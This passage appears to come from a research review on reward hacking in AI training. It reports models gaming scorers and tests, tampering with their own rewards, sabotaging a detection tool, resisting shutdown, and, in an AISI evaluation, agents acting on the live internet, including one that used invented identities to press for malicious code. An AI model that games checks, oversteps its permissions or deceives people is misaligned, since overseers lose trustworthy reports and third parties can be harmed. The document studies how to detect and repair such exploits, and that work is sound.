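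The extra access also improved the defense against attackers that couldn't read the verifier, as deployed agents usually can't. Honest success was 2.6 points lower, which could be due to chance with 306 attempts per version. In this experiment, searching with access found many more real flaws and led to few or no extra rejections of honest work.

The earlier KernelBench experiments by Zhong and colleagues show that a search without access can be misleading. When the attacker couldn't read the verifier and tasks didn't share repairs, the loop classified its test task as robust after two rounds. Opus 4.7's unaided attacks on that task succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any hardening. When the attacker could read the code, the loop ran for eight rounds and Opus 4.7's success rate fell to zero.

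Hardening also worked when attackers without the code shared repairs across 100 tasks, which reduced Opus 4.7's success rate to 6%. On Terminal Bench, access alone and sharing alone did about equally well against unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded 24.0% of the time after hardening with access and 22.3% after hardening with sharing. Many weak searches that pool their findings can therefore provide some of the same benefit as one better-informed search.

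One KernelBench exploit shows how reading the verifier's code can help an attacker. The verifier reported a submission's speedup relative to a reference program, so slowing the reference raised the score as much as speeding up the submission. An attacker that could read the code exploited this and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Attackers with access used this exploit successfully twice, while none of 49 attempts without access found it.

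This example is weaker evidence than the ablation. Zhong and colleagues don't state how many attempts with access produced those two successes, so the rates can't be compared. An exploit that attackers find in 2% of attempts would also have about a 37% chance of not appearing in 49 attempts. The researchers note that the idea doesn't strictly require the code, because an agent could reach it by thinking carefully about how speedup is calculated. The exploit is therefore a good example of what testers want extra access to reveal, since a more skilled system could plausibly find it without that access.

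### A visible scorer in METR's tests

In tests where nobody told them to attack the scorer, agents also cheated more when they could see it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on two sets of tasks. In RE-Bench, which covers AI research and development, o3 could see the entire scoring function and tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%). In HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, it tried to cheat in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

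METR suggests that letting the model see the scorer may have drawn its attention to bypassing the scorer, as well as making the bypass easier. This matters when interpreting any test that gives a model extra information, because the information may increase the model's propensity to exploit a flaw as well as help it find one.

However, the comparison between RE-Bench and HCAST doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. METR also looked for cheating differently in each set. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the three tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, they used another model to flag suspicious runs and reviewed those by hand. Reading every run uncovered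 many failed attempts to cheat that a search for high scores would have missed, so the more thorough inspection on RE-Bench may have widened the gap.

METR compared the two detection methods on a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the methods found five cases. The search for high scores found three of them, and the monitoring model found four. Five cases are too few to establish how accurate either method is, but they give no reason to think that differences in detection alone explain a roughly 40-fold difference.

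The full results also show that a visible scorer isn't enough to produce cheating. All 39 cases on RE-Bench came from three tasks, and METR reports none in the 55 runs on the other tasks. On one of the three, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. Without that task, the RE-Bench rate falls to 17%, still about 23 times the HCAST rate. On another, o3 often tried to read contest answers that it wrongly assumed were available, and METR still counted these attempts as reward hacking.

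### Planted opportunities

Testers can build a flaw into a task and record whether an agent exploits it, instead of making an existing flaw easier to find. Every task with a planted flaw has an available exploit, and if the exploit is simple enough, nearly any agent can carry it out. Differences in how often agents use it then come mostly from their propensity to exploit flaws and from whether they notice the opportunity.

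ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, uses tasks from existing programming benchmarks, but with tests that contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so every pass shows that the agent departed from them, and researchers don't need a judge to decide which passes are exploits. But a pass doesn't show what the agent believed. The agent might have concluded that the tests contain the real requirements and the instructions are out of date, especially if it had no way to ask.

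Agents can still play honestly in the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Depending on the game, the researchers planted the solution in a file, introduced a bug into the rules, or gave the agent access to its opponent's private instructions. Software recorded each time an agent used one of these exploits. Across 12 models, the average rate was 34.8% for the bugs, 17.5% for reading an opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the solution files and 3.8% for changing an opponent's instructions. Rates for the same kind of exploit varied widely between games.

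One of these experiments separates having access to an answer from discovering that access. The researchers hid the answer to a Wordle game in a file, with six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, they told the model where the file was. At the next, the model only had to list the files in its own folder to find it. At the hardest, the answer was encrypted in a crowded set of folders. Each model played 30 times per level. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 used the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

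Both models were able to read files, and the file with the answer was equally open to them at the first two levels. The difference was a sentence in their instructions about where to find the answer. It may only have given them information they would not otherwise have looked for. But a model could also take the sentence as permission to use the answer, in which case it changed propensity too. Testers could check this by adding a warning that the file is off limits while still stating its location.

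Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) varied the instructions similarly in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They gave each of 89 command-line tasks an added folder containing the reference solution and the tests, then ran five models with five different instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | An information leak may exist, don't use it | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
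|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The models had the same skills and permissions in all five columns, so the large differences must come from how the instructions affected their willingness or attention. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic, because developers can't name a flaw they don't know about. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models and didn't reduce it for Gemini.

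A recorded access doesn't always mean the model intended to cheat. The note in the planted folder says what the files are for but doesn't explicitly forbid reading them. In one run without an added instruction, Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Some users would welcome that. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also warns that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a less capable one may trigger a planted bug by accident.

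Planting opportunities also doesn't reveal which other exploits are open. An agent that passes a task through an unplanted flaw counts as not having cheated, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. A model's cheating rate on one kind of opportunity doesn't predict its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models two other tests, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 used the planted folders more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

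### When a grant misleads

Giving a model extra access or information in a test can reveal an exploit that no later system would find without the same help. Suppose a developer has left a random 20-character key in a verifier's code, and any submission containing the key gets full marks. A weak model that reads the code can use the key at once, while a far stronger model without the code has no realistic chance of guessing it. Removing the key is still sensible, but the weak model's success would poorly predict the stronger model's behavior.

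KernelBench may contain many such cases. After Zeng and colleagues separated the verifiers from the agents, but before they made any other repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 74.2% of attacks when it could read the code, while Opus 5 succeeded in only 3.1% without access to it. Access to the code therefore helped far more than Opus 5's extra skill did. A much stronger model might find some of Gemini's exploits without the code, but others might depend on details that no model could infer.

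Testers can sort these exploits by the facts they rely on. Slowing the reference program relies on knowing that the score is a ratio, which an agent could infer from the task, whereas it couldn't infer a secret key. This distinction holds only if the agent can't get the code, and a skilled agent may be able to. In the Hugging Face incident, according to METR, agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn how their scorer worked. They used skill to get the kind of information that testers would otherwise have granted.

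Extra access does not necessarily make up for all the skill a weaker optimizer lacks. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, Luna and Opus 5 could both read the verifiers, yet Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after Luna's loop ended. Opus 5 also succeeded in 12.1% of attempts when it could see the task but not the code, so the loop had left open flaws that Opus 5 could exploit with less access than Luna had. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that their loop defended better against attacks devised by agents than against published ones. They attribute this to human-discovered exploits that require creative leaps agents currently miss.

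When a stronger model becomes available, developers can check how well access to the verifier's code made up for the weaker model's lack of capability. They would keep the unrepaired verifier, let the stronger model attack it without the code, and measure what share of its exploits the weaker model had already found with the code. A high share would support granting the same access when testing for the next generation. Any exploits that only the stronger model found would show where access to the code was not enough. If the weaker model found exploits that the stronger one did not, these could be false alarms or could require an even stronger model to find without the code.

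### Tests that look artificial

The more unusual the extra access or information, the more likely an agent is to notice it is being tested. A folder of answers beside the task looks like a mistake or a trap, and either belief could change what the agent does. An agent that suspects a trap may leave the folder alone, which lowers the measured propensity. An agent that believes the task is a game may think unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, as METR suggests could happen in cybersecurity tests.

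METR tried to make one RE-Bench task seem more consequential by telling o3 that scientists would use its program in research on Alzheimer's disease. o3 planned to cheat in its first response in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20 under the original instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. METR acknowledges that the story probably still seemed obviously contrived to o3, so the result doesn't show how o3 would behave if it believed the stakes were real.

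An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when testers openly tell it to attack the objective, as in the hardening experiments. These tests measure what the agent can do, so its surroundings don't have to seem natural, but testers still have to consider whether it might deliberately perform badly. To measure propensity, they need opportunities that could plausibly occur in ordinary work, such as a solution left in a project's version history.

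### Containing what a test enables

A realistic grant of access can also let an agent cause real harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks to test their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluators had enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and responses, to learn the most that the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organizations.

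Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

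AISI wasn't testing a flawed reward. The runs also don't show how much each grant contributed, because AISI had no comparison group without internet access or with the classifiers on. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, which accidentally recreated the main feature of ImpossibleBench. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

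The ten runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Internet access therefore gave some runs resources that the evaluators never granted, so the ten cases don't give a simple estimate of how often one isolated agent would do the same.

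AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert on July 28, but the behavior had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, as well as finer controls on network access.

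How much containment a test needs depends on what access or information it grants. Zeng and colleagues let their attackers read the verifier but not edit it, so the information posed little danger by itself. Permission to alter a database is also fairly safe if the database is a copy that nothing else uses. Open internet access is much harder to contain because testers can't list everything an agent might reach. A simulated network reduces the danger, but it leaves out some of the people and systems that a deployed agent could exploit, and a capable agent may notice what is missing.

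## Training and equipping exploiters to stand in for future systems

Testers can also strengthen the attacker. An *exploiter* is a system they have prompted, equipped or trained to find exploits, so that it might find today exploits that ordinary models would find only a generation later.

An exploiter needs the ability to carry out an exploit, the knowledge that such an exploit might exist, and the willingness to use it. Willingness adds no capability, but a test with a model that declines to cheat provides little evidence about the objective. The usual ways of building an exploiter add these three things in different proportions, roughly as follows.

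| Method | Ability | Knowledge | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to seek exploits | No | Only what the instructions contain | Yes |
| Memory of failed attempts | No | Yes, about this task | No |
| Several agents working together | Yes, as a group | Yes, if they share findings | Uncertain |
| Fine-tuning on examples of exploits | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on documents about exploits | Little | Yes | Often |

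### Instructions, memory and teams

The easiest exploiter to build is an ordinary model with a different prompt, like the attackers that Zeng and colleagues used to harden verifiers. If the model follows the instruction to cheat, a low tendency to cheat can't explain a failed attack.

Models trained not to cheat may do a poor job when told to exploit an objective. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, early versions tended to hack their rewards. Xiaomi collected such cases, had the model revise the faulty step and continue properly, and added the results to later training. A model with this history might not attack an objective as hard as it could. Testers can check by planting an easy exploit and seeing whether the attacker uses it when told to.

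Memory stops an attacker from repeating failed exploits. Suppose 20 exploits look plausible for a task, only one works, and the attacker picks at random. After 10 attempts, it has a 40% chance of having succeeded without memory and 50% with it. After 20 attempts, the chances are 64% without memory and 100% with it. Memory helps much more if each failure provides information, such as an error message that shows which check rejected the attempt.

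Ten agents working separately are equivalent to ten attempts by one agent. A team adds more when its members share partial results, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, but we can't infer from that incident how much a team would add in a controlled test.

### The elicitation gap

Prompts may leave much of a model's ability unused, creating an *elicitation gap* between what the model shows in a test and what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. By this standard, a test of what an exploiter can already do may tell it to look for flaws but may not give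 it a working exploit.

Testers normally can't measure the gap, because they don't know what the model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a known hidden ability:

1. They took a language model with about seven billion parameters that was good at a task.
2. They trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.
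3. They tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.
4. They compared the result with the model's performance when it did get the password.

Good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. A single one was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had a different password. Poorer demonstrations from an older seven-billion-parameter model helped less, and adding more of them didn't make up the difference.

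When no demonstrations were available, the researchers rewarded correct answers. In one method, the model generated 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on criticizing faulty code, as long as some of the locked model's answers were already good enough to reinforce. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model. A model locked to produce random text never recovered.

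This is encouraging for exploiters when testers have examples of the kind of exploit they are looking for. Without examples, testers can still use the objective as the reward, but training can't reinforce an exploit that never occurs. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. Finding exploits that no person has thought of is such a case.

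Naturally hidden abilities may also be harder to recover, because the researchers deliberately trained their models on the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to bring back. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The experiments don't estimate how much tools or a much larger training run would add.

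### Training a model to exploit

An early experiment tested whether practice on easy exploits leads to worse ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a sequence of flawed tasks that rewarded exploits, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

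Editing the code took little skill, so the training probably changed the model's willingness more than its ability. The resulting exploiter still used the exploit in only about one in 730 attempts, so a test of 1,000 attempts would miss it a quarter of the time.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, used ordinary fine-tuning on more than 1,000 examples. In each, an assistant exploited the stated grading method on a short, harmless task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The fine-tuned models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also exploited new kinds of tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice. This transfer is useful because testers want an exploiter to go beyond the exploits in its training data. But GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

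Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic studied it under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a model knowledge of exploits, through either synthetic documents or hints in its prompts. This opened the discovery gate, so they didn't have to wait for the model to find the exploits by chance. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable.

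The model learned to use the exploits and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a correct program would fail, and hinted at two ways to pass anyway. By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so nearly every time. Their scores on separate evaluations of misbehavior, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, rose as the cheating began, while scores in runs that never learned to cheat did not.

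In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. These models learned to cheat faster, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. Because the documents described exploits as well as presenting them as acceptable, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from knowing about exploits and how much from being willing to use them. Testers could separate the two by comparing these models with ones trained on neutral documents that describe the same exploits.

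Jose and Stastny hoped the documents would prevent the broader misbehavior by teaching the model that cheating was acceptable. The models did say this, even when challenged, but they behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Their average misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. With only four or five runs in each group, this is good evidence of a difference for this model and these tasks, but not for others.

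*Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this technique, developers add a sentence to the training prompt telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to cheat, but they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. The technique can also speed up reward hacking, which would be a drawback in ordinary training but useful for building an exploiter. It may not always work. In a replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

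Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread occurs because a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and to work on the evaluator instead. If so, the same lesson may make an exploiter both good at new tasks and dangerous elsewhere. The inoculation results give some hope that developers can separate the two effects.

### What laboratories do before training

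Xiaomi used a dedicated "hack agent" to prepare the training environments for MiMo-V2.6. Engineers first removed each project's later version history, leftover build files and other places where a solution might remain, and cut off network access. Xiaomi then gave the hack agent examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and had it search the environments for both known and new exploits.

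The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training and that its cleanup hadn't covered. Xiaomi reran the agent after each round of repairs and repeatedly found more weaknesses. The process ended when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is good evidence that an exploiter can find flaws before training begins, but the final round shows only that this particular agent could find no more exploits.

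Xiaomi kept checking during training because the model might discover exploits that the hack agent had missed. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but that figure excludes exploits the monitoring missed. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, a rate just under 2% would mean almost 500 cases per step. The low rate also can't be attributed to the hack agent alone, because Xiaomi had trained the model against cheating and gave confirmed cases no reward.

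Anthropic describes a different use of an exploiter in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations. It deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that had either produced reward hacking in an earlier training run or been found exploitable on review. Anthropic wanted to see what a model might become without its usual protections, rather than to find new flaws.

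In simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk, but this may have made the behavior less realistic. Comparing the trained model with one trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would show how much of the change came from the exploits rather than extra training.

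In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It required the flagged environments to be fixed and to pass a new review before it used them again. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An exploiter can reduce this problem by producing a working exploit, which is harder to dismiss than a warning.

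Training can still uncover flaws that earlier checks missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another model trained by reinforcement learning, calls the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many classes of exploit first appeared in the model's attempts rather than in code review. Blocking one route also pushed the model toward others, for example from a project's version history to the network. The report compares the policy only with code review, so it doesn't show that training would find more flaws than a dedicated exploiter. But a policy in training makes far more attempts than most tests allow, and it adapts to each repair.

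### What an exploiter's success supports

An exploiter's success shows that an exploit is achievable under the test's conditions, but not how often an ordinary model would use it. Luo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between scanning a benchmark, which shows what it permits, and auditing real attempts, which shows what models did. They cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Its scores don't imply that other models' scores on those nine were mostly undeserved.

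The exploiter's base model also limits what the test can find. Fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill, and a small amount of training can make a model willing to use it, but neither reliably adds the skills of a model with ten times as much training. Exploits that need those skills remain in the surrogate-optimizer gap unless extra access lets the exploiter find them.

A trained exploiter needs stricter containment than one that is only following a prompt, because its misbehavior may extend beyond the test. Developers should keep its weights out of deployed products and its transcripts out of other models' training data. The Countdown-Code experiment showed that even a small share of cheating examples can start a model toward regular cheating.

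It is safer to discard an exploiter after the test than to retrain it for ordinary use. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that retraining on a small number of correct answers could suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. But the paper cautions that this may not work for other kinds of misbehavior, and Beigi and colleagues found that a model could stop hacking while still recognizing exploits. Developers may also fail to notice what remains. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests hadn't warned it of misalignment that severe.

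Advocates of exploiters can accept these limits and still argue that a lower bound on the number of exploitable tasks is useful. If an exploiter breaks 30 of 100 tasks and people confirm the exploits, at least 30 tasks need repair, regardless of what future models can do. The developer can fix or remove those tasks before training, and then only has to infer whether stronger systems could exploit the other 70.

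Using several different exploiters raises the lower bound and gives a rough estimate of how many exploits remain undiscovered. Suppose one exploiter finds 30 exploits and another finds 24, with 18 in common, for a total of 36 different exploits. The second found 60% of the first one's exploits, so if its chance of finding an exploit doesn't depend on whether the first found it, its 24 should be about 60% of all the exploits. There would then be about 40 in total, with four still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But models trained on similar data tend to find the same exploits and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out exploits that neither model is capable of finding.

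## Do exploits found by search predict what reinforcement learning will learn?

An exploiter or a hardening loop gives developers a list of ways to beat an objective. Developers who plan to train on that objective also want to know which of these exploits the policy will learn, since they can seldom fix every flaw and some may never matter. Attack success rates aren't enough to predict this, because testers tell an attacker to cheat, while a policy in training usually finds an exploit while attempting the task.

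### What training gets to see

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy produces. Suppose a run draws 1,024 outputs, or *rollouts*, at each training step. An exploit that the policy uses once in 10,000 rollouts should first appear after about ten steps. One that it uses once in 100 million would take about 100,000 steps to appear, and many published experiments stop after a few hundred. Best-of-n with 100 million draws per task would return this rarer exploit on 63% of tasks, so a large enough search can find exploits that an ordinary training run never samples.

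This arithmetic treats the probability as fixed until the exploit appears, but in practice the probability changes as the policy learns other things. For example, a coding agent that learns to open and edit more files may also become more likely to edit the test file.

### How fast a rare exploit grows

Once an exploit has appeared and earned reward, its growth depends on the update rule. If the exploit has probability p and earns A more reward than the policy's other behavior (its advantage), the average reward is pA plus a constant. The slope of that average with respect to the exploit's log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), is A·p(1 − p).

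The plain policy gradient for a softmax policy, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, moves x in proportion to that slope. With η as the learning rate:

dx/dt = ηA·p(1 − p)

For a rare exploit, p(1 − p) is close to p, because the exploit contributes to an update only when the policy samples it. A *natural-gradient* update divides the slope by p(1 − p), which measures how strongly a change in x changes the policy's behavior. The log-odds then rise at a constant rate:

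dx/dt = ηA

Solving both equations gives the time an exploit takes to reach half of all outputs. This time is ln((1 − p)/p)/(ηA) under the natural gradient and, when p is small, roughly 1/(pηA) under the plain gradient. Each column of the table uses the learning rate at which an exploit that starts at one in 100 outputs takes 100 steps.

| Starting probability | Natural gradient | Plain softmax gradient |
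|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 steps | 9,300 steps |
| 1 in 100 million | 400 steps | 92 million steps |

These are averages for exact updates. With sampled outputs, even the natural gradient can't strengthen an exploit until a sample contains it, so the 400 steps in the last row would begin only after a long wait.

Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If only one answer in a group is rewarded, that answer therefore gets extra weight. But in a group of eight that weight can't exceed about 2.5, so the growth of a very rare exploit is still roughly proportional to p. Optimizers used in practice also rescale updates in other ways, so neither column is a forecast for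 a real run.

### Which loophole comes first

Testing a verifier on its own can wrongly predict whether a policy will learn to exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems against several verifiers and compared each verifier's rewards with those of a stronger judge, GPT-4o. One verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for verification, had done well in static tests. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and training eventually collapsed. The same model before fine-tuning was less accurate and often accepted nonsense answers, but the policy trained against it didn't exploit it.

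Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict such outcomes before training. Their judges were language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Some of these judges accept a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each of 14 kinds of nonsense answer, the researchers measured two quantities:

- the false-positive rate, which is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepts the answer
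- the starting policy's propensity to produce that kind of answer

They multiplied the two together, then multiplied the result by the number of responses in each training step (256) to get the *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per step.

On its own, the policy produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. Policies with these natural rates showed no exploitation in 300 steps of training.

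The researchers therefore deliberately raised the propensities. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with nonsense strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these frequencies across three starting policies so that each string appeared once at each frequency, which let them separate the effect of a string's frequency from the effect of the string itself. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges. A string counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of its kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

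Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The last column below gives the probability that each measure ranks an exploited string above an unexploited one, calculated on 24 of the runs.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploit | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the string that training adopted first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. But the 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. The false-positive rate alone also separates exploited from unexploited strings nearly as well as exposure does. Its main weakness is in predicting which string training will adopt first when the judge readily accepts several.

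Exposure also helps explain the case from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The more accurate verifier wrongly accepted the strings that mattered in these runs more often. It accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues saw the policy exploit the more accurate verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate model in one of three.

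They then ran a stricter test, recording their predictions before training. In each of six runs, they seeded only two strings, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. They trained only starting policies for which the two predictions clearly differed, so these runs don't show how well the formula works in close cases.

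In four other runs, a rule rejected one string that the judge would have accepted, as a developer's patch might. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the string that had come to dominate the original run. The model then adopted a different string, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

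The timing of these exploits fits the plain gradient's prediction better than the natural gradient's. Across the 12 first exploits, the step at which exploitation began was proportional to exposure to the power −1.03, close to the plain gradient's prediction of −1. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a growth time with the same form as the natural-gradient formula, but it correlated less strongly with the observed steps than exposure did (0.73, against −0.84). This is only modest support, because there were 14 exploits in total and none were very rare.

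### When an accepted exploit doesn't pay

An exploit also has to get more reward than the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems, a hard set that the base policy solved about 17% of the time and an easy set that it solved about 76% of the time. All the exploitation happened on the hard set. On the easy set, the policy never learned to use some strings with exposures as high as 9.4 rewarded uses per step, although 1.9 had been enough on the hard set.

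Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones. Because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, it gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

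Training discourages an exploit if the judge accepts it less often than the policy's average answer. This explains the patched run that exposure got wrong. The predicted string had a false-positive rate of 30%, while the judge accepted 26% of all answers, which left almost nothing to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues tried a refined score:

propensity × (f − q)/√(q(1 − q))

Here f is the string's false-positive rate and q is the rate at which the judge accepts the starting policy's answers. This score raised the ranking accuracy from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by lowering the rank of strings on easy problems.

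A verifier can even be too faulty for training to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues measured, before any training, how often each of their faulty verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations of an access-control decision. The rate was 50.4%, about chance, for a verifier that checked only the words "allow" or "block", and 20.8% for one that couldn't detect padding. Training against the second did more damage, because the first soon gave every output full marks, leaving no differences in reward for training to reinforce.

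Arunkumar and colleagues combined this audit with a short pilot run that showed how often the reward reached its ceiling. This let them predict which kind of failure a run would produce, but not how much damage it would do.

An exploit's advantage also changes during a run. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second string later became an exploit, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early on, a string competes mainly with honest answers and wrong attempts. Once one exploit makes up most of each group, only a string that the judge accepts more often can gain on it, and only if the policy still produces that string. Exposure therefore predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the one that dominates at the end.

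### Forecasting the onset from cheaper runs

Even if developers know which exploit a model will learn in training, they may not know when. According to *SimHack*, the starting rate of hacking isn't enough to determine the onset, which also depends on the training *recipe*. The recipe includes the prompt order, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The researchers collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. One let the model supply its own test function, and the other gave full marks to any program that passed the examples in the prompt.

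Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else for each training prompt, without modeling the network. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of these behaviors and then shifts the probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch. It learns the size of these shifts from a few real reference runs. To forecast the results of a new recipe, the researchers give the simulator the planned settings and samples from the untrained policy.

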